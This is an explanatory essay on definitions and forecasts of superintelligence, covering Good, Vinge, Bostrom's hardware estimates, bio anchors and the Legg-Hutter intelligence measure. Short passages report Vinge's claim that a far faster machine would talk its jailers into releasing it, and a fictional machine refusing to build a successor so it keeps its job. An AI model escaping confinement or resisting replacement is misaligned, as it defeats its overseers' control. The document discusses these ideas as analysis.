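# Superintelligence: definitions, forecasts of when AI will outperform humans, and the analyses of Bostrom and Yampolskiy

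## What superintelligence means and how it differs from human-level AI

A superintelligence is an intellect that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one yet. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine". Writers now usually quote *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which tentatively defines the term as an intellect that, across "virtually all domains of interest", "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans". When the intellect is a machine, it is called artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

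Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for many years, has written about superintelligence since the 1990s. In his 2014 book, he examines how a superintelligence could arise and why people might fail to control it. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety. In *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), he uses computer science to study the same prospect, and in later work he argues that nobody could fully control such a system.

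### Bostrom's wording, piece by piece

An "intellect" here is anything that thinks, whatever it is made of. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives an earlier version of the definition, which allows for a digital computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue.

"Cognitive performance" refers to results on mental rather than physical tasks, regardless of how a system achieves them. Bostrom's definition therefore doesn't need a theory of intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies three different conceptions of intelligence in his book and treats the missing discussion of the term as the book's biggest problem. The gap probably does less harm to the definition, since people can compare scores without agreeing on what produces them, though the comparison depends heavily on which scores are included.

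The definition doesn't quantify "greatly". "Virtually all" allows for a few fields in which people still do better, and "of interest" presumably means of interest to us, though the definition doesn't list the fields. The 1998 version does give scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as examples.

The least precise word in definitions of superintelligence is "humans". In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as something much smarter than "the best human brains", which is a far higher bar than the ordinary person. Wilks (2019), a critic, quotes another of Bostrom's definitions, which uses "the best current human minds", and says Bostrom concedes that this wording is vague.

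Right after his 2014 definition, in a passage reproduced in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), Bostrom says that he takes no position on how a superintelligence works or whether it has conscious experience. He grants that consciousness might matter a great deal morally, but his subject is what would bring such an intellect about and what would follow from it. The definition doesn't mention goals either, so a superintelligence in this sense could have any goals, and whether great intelligence tends to bring good ones is a separate question. Nor does the term imply unlimited power. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that even a system far above human level would run into physical limits and problems too hard for any computer.

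### Narrow AI, human-level AI and AGI

A narrow AI system performs well in one domain or a few, sometimes better than any person, but is of no use outside them. In 2014 Bostrom classed essentially every system then in use as narrow. That is no longer a fair description of the field, since a single language model can now write, program, translate and do mathematics.

Human-level AI roughly matches a person across most mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means the same thing but emphasises breadth. According to *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by the AI evaluation organisation METR, one early use of the term appeared in 1997 in writing on international security, where it meant systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions compare AI with human mental abilities instead of focusing on industrial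 and military uses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard.

AGI means AI that matches people, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. Bostrom expected the interval between the two to be short, and compared AI to a train that would probably rush straight through "Humanville Station". This comparison assumes there is a recognisable point at which machines are level with us, and whether there is one depends on how AGI is defined.

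### What a definition has to settle

Anyone defining human-level AI or superintelligence has to decide whom to compare the machine with, how many tasks to include, what margin to require and what conditions to set. Authors often make some of these choices without stating them.

People vary enormously at any given task, which Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists as a core problem with the phrase "human level". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that ability also varies with culture, schooling and access to tools, so "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference. The comparison could be with the median person, the best specialist or an organised group. Genewein and colleagues use the median person for AGI and a large, well-coordinated body of experts for ASI. This choice alone can decide whether a system qualifies, since one that writes and codes better than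 the average person may still fall short of a more capable comparison group. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance definitions of AGI succeed only when someone picks a favourable group of humans without saying so.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo compares AI with humans using two variables, the time allowed for a task and the number of human experts. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he defines a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* to finish. A one-second AGI must outperform them at tasks such as recognising objects in a picture. A one-year AGI would outperform them at nearly everything, because most projects can be broken into shorter pieces. The second variable, *n*, is the number of experts working together against the AI. According to AISafety.info's *What is the t-AGI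 framework?*, Ngo considers superintelligence to be roughly an AI that can outperform eight billion people working together for one year. Writers who use this framework have to specify the time and number of people, which the term "human-level" leaves unstated.

The range of tasks is just as unsettled, and whoever claims generality usually also picks the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues limit their own choice by fixing ten abilities in advance, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a standard psychological model of human cognition. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score. They leave out motor skills and specialised professional know-how. It is also unsettled what counts as being able to do a task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that can do something straight away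 from AI that can learn to do it. For example, a person who has never touched a cello cannot play one straight away but may learn to, given some years.

Hardly anyone specifies how far an AI must surpass humans to count as superintelligent. Chess has a rating scale that measures how far ahead a program is, but there is no such scale for general wisdom. Genewein and colleagues think a sharp line is unnecessary. They treat intelligence as a continuum and require only that the gap between AGI and ASI be large.

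The conditions under which machines are compared with humans get the least attention, though they may matter most in practice. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level". It is for some purposes, for instance if the worry is that the machine might use illicit means to get resources, but not for the labour market, because no employer would pay for it. AI Impacts also finds it hard to say whether a machine counts as human-level if it replaces all hairdressers by giving slightly worse but very cheap haircuts.

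Outside help complicates comparisons between machines and humans. Bostrom's 2014 table of game-playing programs includes Eurisko, which won the US championship in a naval war game in 1981 and 1982, and which he rates as superhuman "in collaboration with human". A definition that requires machines to work unaided would exclude it. A usable definition also has to specify which tools humans may use, because better tools let people do more and so raise the human standard. At the absurd extreme, Genewein and colleagues note, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then having it do the task.

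### Four test cases

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's chess engines beat the best human players by a wide margin, at low cost and without help. They fall short of superintelligence only in the number of tasks they can do. Bostrom writes of the chess program: "It plays chess; it can do no other." A special-purpose algorithm was enough for grandmaster play, which people had once assumed would need abstract concepts, flexible planning and perhaps a model of the opponent's mind. Bostrom does allow for "domain-specific" superintelligence, and Erler and Müller give as examples Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi. Neither system comes near the definition of superintelligence without that qualifier.

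A copy of an ordinary mind running a thousand times faster would get through a year of thinking in about nine hours. It would get the same average score as the original on an untimed exam, but with a one-day deadline it would have almost three years of thinking time. Bostrom counts this as a form of superintelligence, speed superintelligence, which Pablo describes in *Speed superintelligence* as a typical human mind's abilities at much greater speed. It is less clear whether the copy meets the 1998 wording, because that depends on whether speed and learning count. A fast average mind is not obviously "much smarter" than Einstein, and there may be problems that it would never solve at any speed. If the definition lets the copy learn, however, it could spend the equivalent of a career on one field after another and reach expert level in dozens of them within a calendar year.

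A large company can do things that no individual can. Around 1998, by Bostrom's figure, it took some 400 engineers to produce a new computer chip. But Bostrom argued that companies are not superintelligent, because they are not intellects and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company reacts no faster than a single person would, because an employee has to do the reacting and any cleverness the organisation has went into its procedures months earlier.

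Having many parts doesn't disqualify a company from being a superintelligence. By 2014 Bostrom accepted that a system of many smaller intellects could qualify, provided that the whole vastly outperformed anything now in existence across many general domains. Existing companies don't perform that well. If the definition instead compares the machine with organised groups, as Genewein and colleagues do for ASI, then companies are part of the standard and can hardly exceed it by much.

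The hardest system to classify is one that equals the best expert in every field but surpasses none of them in their own field. It doesn't qualify as superintelligent under the 1998 wording, because it is no smarter than the best brains in any field. It easily qualifies under the 2014 wording if "humans" means ordinary people. It also qualifies if it is compared with each person as a whole, because no one has ever had that combination of skills. The leading virologist, for example, would equal it in virology but be far behind in contract law, topology and everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues expressly exclude the combined skills of all educated people from their definition of AGI, so the system would far exceed what they require. Genewein and colleagues place it between AGI and ASI and say it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. That seems right, but the classification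 depends heavily on whether "the best human" means one person or a different person for each subject.

### Why "human-level" may not be one moment

Real systems have more uneven abilities than the hypothetical chess program and all-round expert, one of which excels at a single task while the other is equally good at everything. Dr. Fill, a crossword program that Bostrom describes, finished in the top quarter at a 2012 tournament against human solvers. It solved without a mistake the puzzle that people found hardest, but stumbled on a couple of unusual ones that involved spelling backwards or writing answers diagonally.

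If machines reach human level at each skill on a different date, they will match people at everything only on the last of those dates, when their other skills will have had extra years to improve. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) gives the example of arithmetic, at which a machine with the full set of human skills would be far better than any human. AI Impacts says that the AI people picture as an even match for humans would be "very super-human". Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

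The argument holds only if machines match humans in different skills at widely spaced dates. If the important skills arrived together, a machine would have little time to pull ahead in any one of them before it matched humans in the rest. In 2014 there was some reason to expect the most important skills to arrive together. Bostrom reported a common view that a machine that understood language as well as a human adult would also be able to do everything else the human mind can do, or be very close to it.

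Later measurements don't fit that view well. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a leading 2025 model that others have since overtaken, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest abilities of the systems it covered. Planning, reasoning about means to an end, and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The overall level differed between systems, but the ranking of abilities stayed much the same. If that pattern lasts, better models will improve across the board but remain uneven, and their strong abilities will be far above ours by the time the weak ones catch up. Some abilities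 are already very strong. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, among the work of current AI.

Human ability is also an uneven standard. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists in whatever helped their ancestors survive and only look general to themselves. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess by human standards but poor by those of a modern computer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, so in practice people can handle only a sliver of all possible problems. Theirs is the stronger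 argument about actual human performance. But the dispute is mostly about the word "general" in AGI, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require people to be general, only to have some level of ability in each domain.

Several writers would rather drop the term "human-level". *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that even in chess, programs didn't reach human level on an exact day, though there was a later time when they could easily beat the champion. *relative ability* says the phrase derails conversations. One substitute would be "competitive with a human", for a machine with some superhuman talents and some gaps. AI Impacts finds that hard to define, because companies already pay more for certain machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman. AI Impacts therefore keeps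 the strict meaning, at least as good as a person at every skill, but warns that what people predict for human-level AI may start to happen before any machine meets the definition.

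## The first definitions and the first predicted dates, 1965 to 2008

I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described runaway machine intelligence in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report on early neural networks. He wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He took the idea a little further in 1962, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version that writers now quote.

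### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Like Bostrom in 1998, he compares the machine with the cleverest people, but he is stricter in that he allows no exceptions.

Good then points out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than any engineer and could design machines better than itself. He says this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever advanced. He concludes that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to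 keep it under control".

The early steps of Good's argument are hard to dispute, since the definition only fixes what a word means and designing machines plainly takes thought. The claim that the machine could improve on itself is slightly less certain. If engineers designed it, a machine far better at design should be able to improve on their work. But Good expected it to be a large neural network that learns much as a child does, so its makers might not know why it was clever. Being better at design than they are would then be less of a guarantee that it could improve on itself.

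Good's argument depends most on the premise of an explosion, which requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by an amount that doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose we could measure "better", and every machine designed a successor 10% better than itself. After fifty generations the machines would be about 117 times better than the first. If each gain were only half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), they would never get more than about 21% better. The generations also have to be short, since fifty of them at ten years each would take five centuries. Good's definition doesn't specify the size of the gains or the time between them, and he asserts that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen without giving an argument for it.

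Later writers noticed the gap in Good's argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats Good's step as a question about growth rates when a mind uses its thinking to improve its thinking, and calls it an open problem. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), Bostrom grants that AI research may run into diminishing returns once people and machines have made the easy improvements, and sees no clear way to predict whether it will. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument and builds his own version on it.

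Good's argument also depends on somebody building the first ultraintelligent machine, and he gives an economic reason to expect it. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agrees that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thinks it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

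His 1962 paper gives some reasons for expecting the last stages of development to be cheap. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms took only about a million of those years. Good infers that the main problem is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more than that, and one equal to the baby Newton only a small percentage more again. This argument is suggestive at best, because the time evolution took is a poor guide to engineering costs, and a machine equal to Newton still wouldn't far surpass every human.

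In the same paper he takes seriously the possibility of a ceiling, though he thinks the odds are against it and gives no figure. Machines might be superb at storing and finding information, and even write music and poetry at great speed, but remain "uninspired by gifted human standards". He wonders in a note whether a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, would have insuperable problems of organisation, as companies and countries can when they grow too large. If there is a ceiling, he puts his hopes in specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way to break it.

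Good also briefly addresses a worry from science fiction, that a machine might refuse to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This is an early version of what people now call recursive self-improvement.

Many people drop the proviso about docility when they quote the passage. The proviso is awkwardly circular, because the machine must already be docile if it is to tell us how to keep it docile. Good had written in 1959 that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he tried to estimate the monetary value of an ultraintelligent machine. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested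 that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative.

### Good's dates

The 1965 paper concludes that it is "more probable than not" that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, Good had guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected the machine within a few decades and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

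He was not unusually optimistic for the time. The journalist Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky reportedly added that the machine would reach genius level within a few more months, and that its powers would be incalculable a few months after that.

No ultraintelligent machine was built in the twentieth century, and none exists today. A single miss doesn't refute a forecast of "more probable than not", since such forecasts should fail fairly often. But Good's forecast missed by a wide margin, because it allowed thirty-five years and more than sixty have passed since he published it.

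His guesses about the design have held up much better than his dates, which were decades out. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, trained partly by positive and negative reinforcement. It would need to handle ordinary language very well, and he thought it might learn the meanings of words through training, without anyone first solving the theoretical problems of semantics. That is a fair description of today's language models, except that he thought the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters.

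Good's view of the danger changed too. The 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected in autobiographical notes from 1998 that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

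### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s, but Vinge thinks von Neumann meant ordinary technological progress.

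Vinge names four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network could do the same together with its users. People could become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists could find ways to improve the human brain. He suspects that amplifying human intelligence will be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He says that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

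He also takes the number of routes as a reason for confidence that the event will happen. This is weaker support than it looks because, by his own account, the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would have delayed all three.

His dates also come largely from the hardware trend. In the essay, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, that is, by 2023. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising AI in thirty years for thirty years, so he also gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." It did not occur before 2005, and about four years remain until the end of 2030.

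He argues that nobody can see far beyond the Singularity, for two reasons. First, animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can run through "what if" cases in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thinks minds that ran such simulations much faster than ours would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals. Second, these minds would create still more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last. Changes that people had expected to take a million years might then come within a century.

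The other reason is that the new minds might differ from ours in kind. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity". He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If it wouldn't, we may be just as unable to reach the insights of strongly superhuman minds, and our models of what they would do are of little use. Vinge says science fiction writers noticed this first, because their attempts to extrapolate kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

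The argument from speed is no stronger than Good's premise that there will be an intelligence explosion. The dog example doesn't need that premise and seems stronger, but it also counts against some of Vinge's own claims, because if our models fail beyond that point, they can't predict either disaster or paradise. Vinge admits that he has only analogies, yet he is sure that Good's machine wouldn't be our tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also doubts that such a machine could be kept locked up. He argues that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to the prisoner's release.

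Vinge describes what we would see if he were wrong. Single neurons might turn out to be far more powerful computers than most people thought, in which case machines would be far less powerful than the brain. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because hardware would have become too complex for engineers to design. The supercomputer records below show that performance didn't level off then.

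### Bostrom's hardware estimate

Bostrom wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1997 to set out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, and published it in 1998. His definition required a superintelligence to surpass the best human brains, and it excluded companies and the scientific community. Good had been less strict about groups, writing in 1962 that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or many.

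To find a date, Bostrom estimates how much computing the brain does and then works out when the fastest computer will do as much. He multiplies four numbers:

- about 10^11 neurons in the brain
- about 5 × 10^3 synapses, or connections, for each neuron
- about 10^2 signals a second along each synapse
- about 5 bits of information in each signal

The product is 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^17. He thinks the true figure can't be much higher and may be a lot lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal distinguishable from the brain's background noise. He concedes in a note that finer timing of the signals would raise the figure tenfold, but he believes his other numbers are too high.

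His lower figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who set out the method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). Moravec starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because people understand what it does and have written robot vision programs that do something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

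Moravec supports this figure with chess. When playing chess, Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and it played about as well as Kasparov. This result fits his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec calls that plausible but gives no independent evidence for it, and a different fraction would support a different estimate.

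The scaling from retina to brain matters even more. Bostrom says Moravec worked out the capacity of a single neuron and multiplied by the number of neurons, but Moravec scaled by size, and the two methods give results that differ by a factor of a hundred. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many, so counting neurons would give about 10^12 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12, so by that measure human-level hardware already existed when Bostrom was writing. Size may well be the better measure, since much of the brain consists of connections between neurons, but choosing it is a judgement.

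Experts at the time disagreed even more widely. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with Moravec's earlier estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than is generally believed, in which case, Vinge says, computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

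### Counting the doublings

Bostrom used Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals, to turn an amount of computing into a date. He took the doubling time to be 18 months, though data at the time suggested it might be as short as 12. He then counted how many doublings it would take to reach each target from 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997. The last row of the table is for a more detailed simulation of the brain, which Bostrom considered only in 2005.

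| Operations a second | Increase needed | Doublings | Date if 12 months each | Date if 18 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 67 times | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 |
| 10^17 | 67,000 times | 16.0 | about the start of 2014 | start of 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 170,000 times | 17.3 | 2015 | about the start of 2024 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 13 million times | 23.7 | 2021 | 2033 |

Bostrom gives 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate, though 2008 is about a year later than the calculation requires. For the upper estimate he gives 2015 to 2024, which fits the unrounded product of 2.5 × 10^17. The rounded figure would have given 2014 to 2022.

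The table shows that even large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power change the predicted date fairly little. A tenfold error shifts it by only three to five years, and the hundredfold disagreement over how to scale up the retina shifts it by no more than ten. But the method assumes that computing power will keep doubling, and Bostrom thought that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012. His upper dates therefore lie outside the period for which he trusted it.

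He also says that these dates are for the world's best supercomputer, and that AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for a machine of the same power. Moravec gives this delay more weight. He expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within about a decade, but saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people already exist. He therefore predicted human-like machines for the 2020s, when he expected the computing power for one "brain" to cost perhaps $1,000.

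### The software, and what would follow

Bostrom's case also depends on software, which he proposes to create by copying the brain's working principles but not every detail. That would take powerful hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure for the network, and plenty of sensory input from cameras and microphones.

Bostrom expected the initial structure to be the difficult part. If each of our abilities depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, researchers would have a huge amount to discover. He thought this unlikely because the cortex is so adaptable. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the part of a young ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one region can take over another's function, the genes presumably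 don't specify much about either.

Bostrom offers "a wild guess" that learning the principles would take about fifteen years, until 2012. He bases this mainly on the progress of computational neuroscience, which had barely existed fifteen years earlier.

Bostrom also explains why AI was such a disappointment in the 1970s and 1980s. He relies on Moravec's finding that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but each research group's budget for them fell just as fast. A million instructions a second is roughly insect level on Moravec's scale, and Bostrom says the programs' intelligence was roughly insect level too. This explanation removes one argument against AI, but it doesn't show that better hardware would have been enough.

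Bostrom expects superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. One reason is Good's feedback loop, in which AIs help to build better AIs, but his other reasons don't depend on it. Investors would put far more money into the field. An AI could copy a skill from another AI immediately, whereas each human has to learn it afresh. Even if nobody improved the software, faster hardware would make the same AI think faster. In 2000 he calculated that if hardware speed doubled every two years, there would be seven doublings in the fourteen years after human-level AI, and machines could then think more than a hundred times as fast as people.

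The argument from faster hardware is the most solid of these, but it supports only the weakest conclusion, a fast human-like mind, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. It also assumes that hardware keeps improving for a decade or more after human-level AI arrives.

### The postscripts and the supercomputer records

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper between 1998 and 2008. In the first two, he reported that hardware was on schedule or a little ahead. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate for the brain well inside the predicted window. In the same postscript he wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

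He also mentioned a new project called Blue Brain, which planned to simulate a small piece of cortex in much greater biological detail. Simulating a whole brain in that much detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a hundred times his own upper estimate. His estimate could still be right, since intelligence may not need all that detail, but any such estimate depends heavily on which features of a neuron one thinks a computer has to reproduce.

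In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had set out "the case for" superhuman AI by 2033 without meaning to deny that there was a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by that date at less than 50%. He therefore did not intend the 1998 abstract as a prediction.

Supercomputers also reached the upper hardware figure within its predicted window. TOP500 (2018), which ranks the world's fastest computers, put Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in first place in June 2018 with 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second. The previous leader, China's Sunway TaihuLight, had reached just under 10^17 two years earlier. From December 1997 to June 2018 the record doubled about every fifteen months on average, midway between Bostrom's two assumptions. His extrapolation was a very good twenty-year forecast of supercomputer speed.

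It was much less useful as a guide to AI. Nobody had human-level AI in 2005 or 2018, the dates based on the two estimates of the brain's processing power. The software guess was also wrong, because by 2012 researchers still didn't understand the brain well enough to copy its principles. Later progress came largely by other means. Developers now train the largest language models with backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by passing their errors backwards through the layers. Bostrom had doubted this method because he thought it worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly.

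### Dating AI by hardware alone

Hardware as powerful as the brain might not be enough to produce intelligent machines. In 1993, Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so that intelligent machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. They could also arrive before hardware matches the brain, because a better program might need less computing than the brain does. Bostrom thought 10^14 operations per second was probably about the minimum, but he didn't rule out a lower figure.

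Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a harsher view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), whose subtitle calls the method "the trick that never works". Part of it is an invented dialogue in which Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. This is a little unfair to the real Moravec, at least as of 1998, when he expected cheap machines in the 2020s. But the objection applies well enough to anyone who assumes that AI will arrive as soon as the hardware does.

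More recent forecasters have tried to repair the method by adding a term for software. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, and arrived at dates centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected researchers to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Another forecaster put corrected growth rates into a later version of the model and got 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to that review, is more critical. It argues that the hard part is estimating how much computing human-level AI needs, which Cotra also got wrong.

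Bostrom's software guess was too early and Cotra's was too slow, so no simple correction would have fixed both. In both forecasts, the hardware numbers came from long records and held up well, while the software numbers were based on little evidence. Bostrom called his a wild guess, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time thinking about algorithmic progress than about any of the other three main parts of her model.

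## A mathematical measure of intelligence and Chalmers's argument, 2007 to 2010

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a scale that would show how much more intelligent a machine is than a person. Good, Vinge and Bostrom had all written about such machines without one. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter works on the mathematics of ideal learning machines. They started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed that definition as a formula.

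### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing keys. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every agent understands instructions, much as people use rewards to train dogs. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

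The agent's score is a weighted sum over all environments μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
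- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the score, which lies between 0 and 1.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The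 criticism has some merit, since the situations that matter most to people don't necessarily have short descriptions.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude learner that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it could exploit simple patterns in many environments.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

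Hutter had already defined the agent that maximises the score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of environments in which that observation was likely and lowers that of the rest. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent has a higher weighted average across environments, but AIXI doesn't do best in every one, and Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program may beat it on a particular benchmark.

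Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. Showing that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever without producing an answer, and no general method can identify them all. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would take an impossible amount of computing. An ordinary agent's exact score cannot be computed for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing the agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

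### The choice of reference machine

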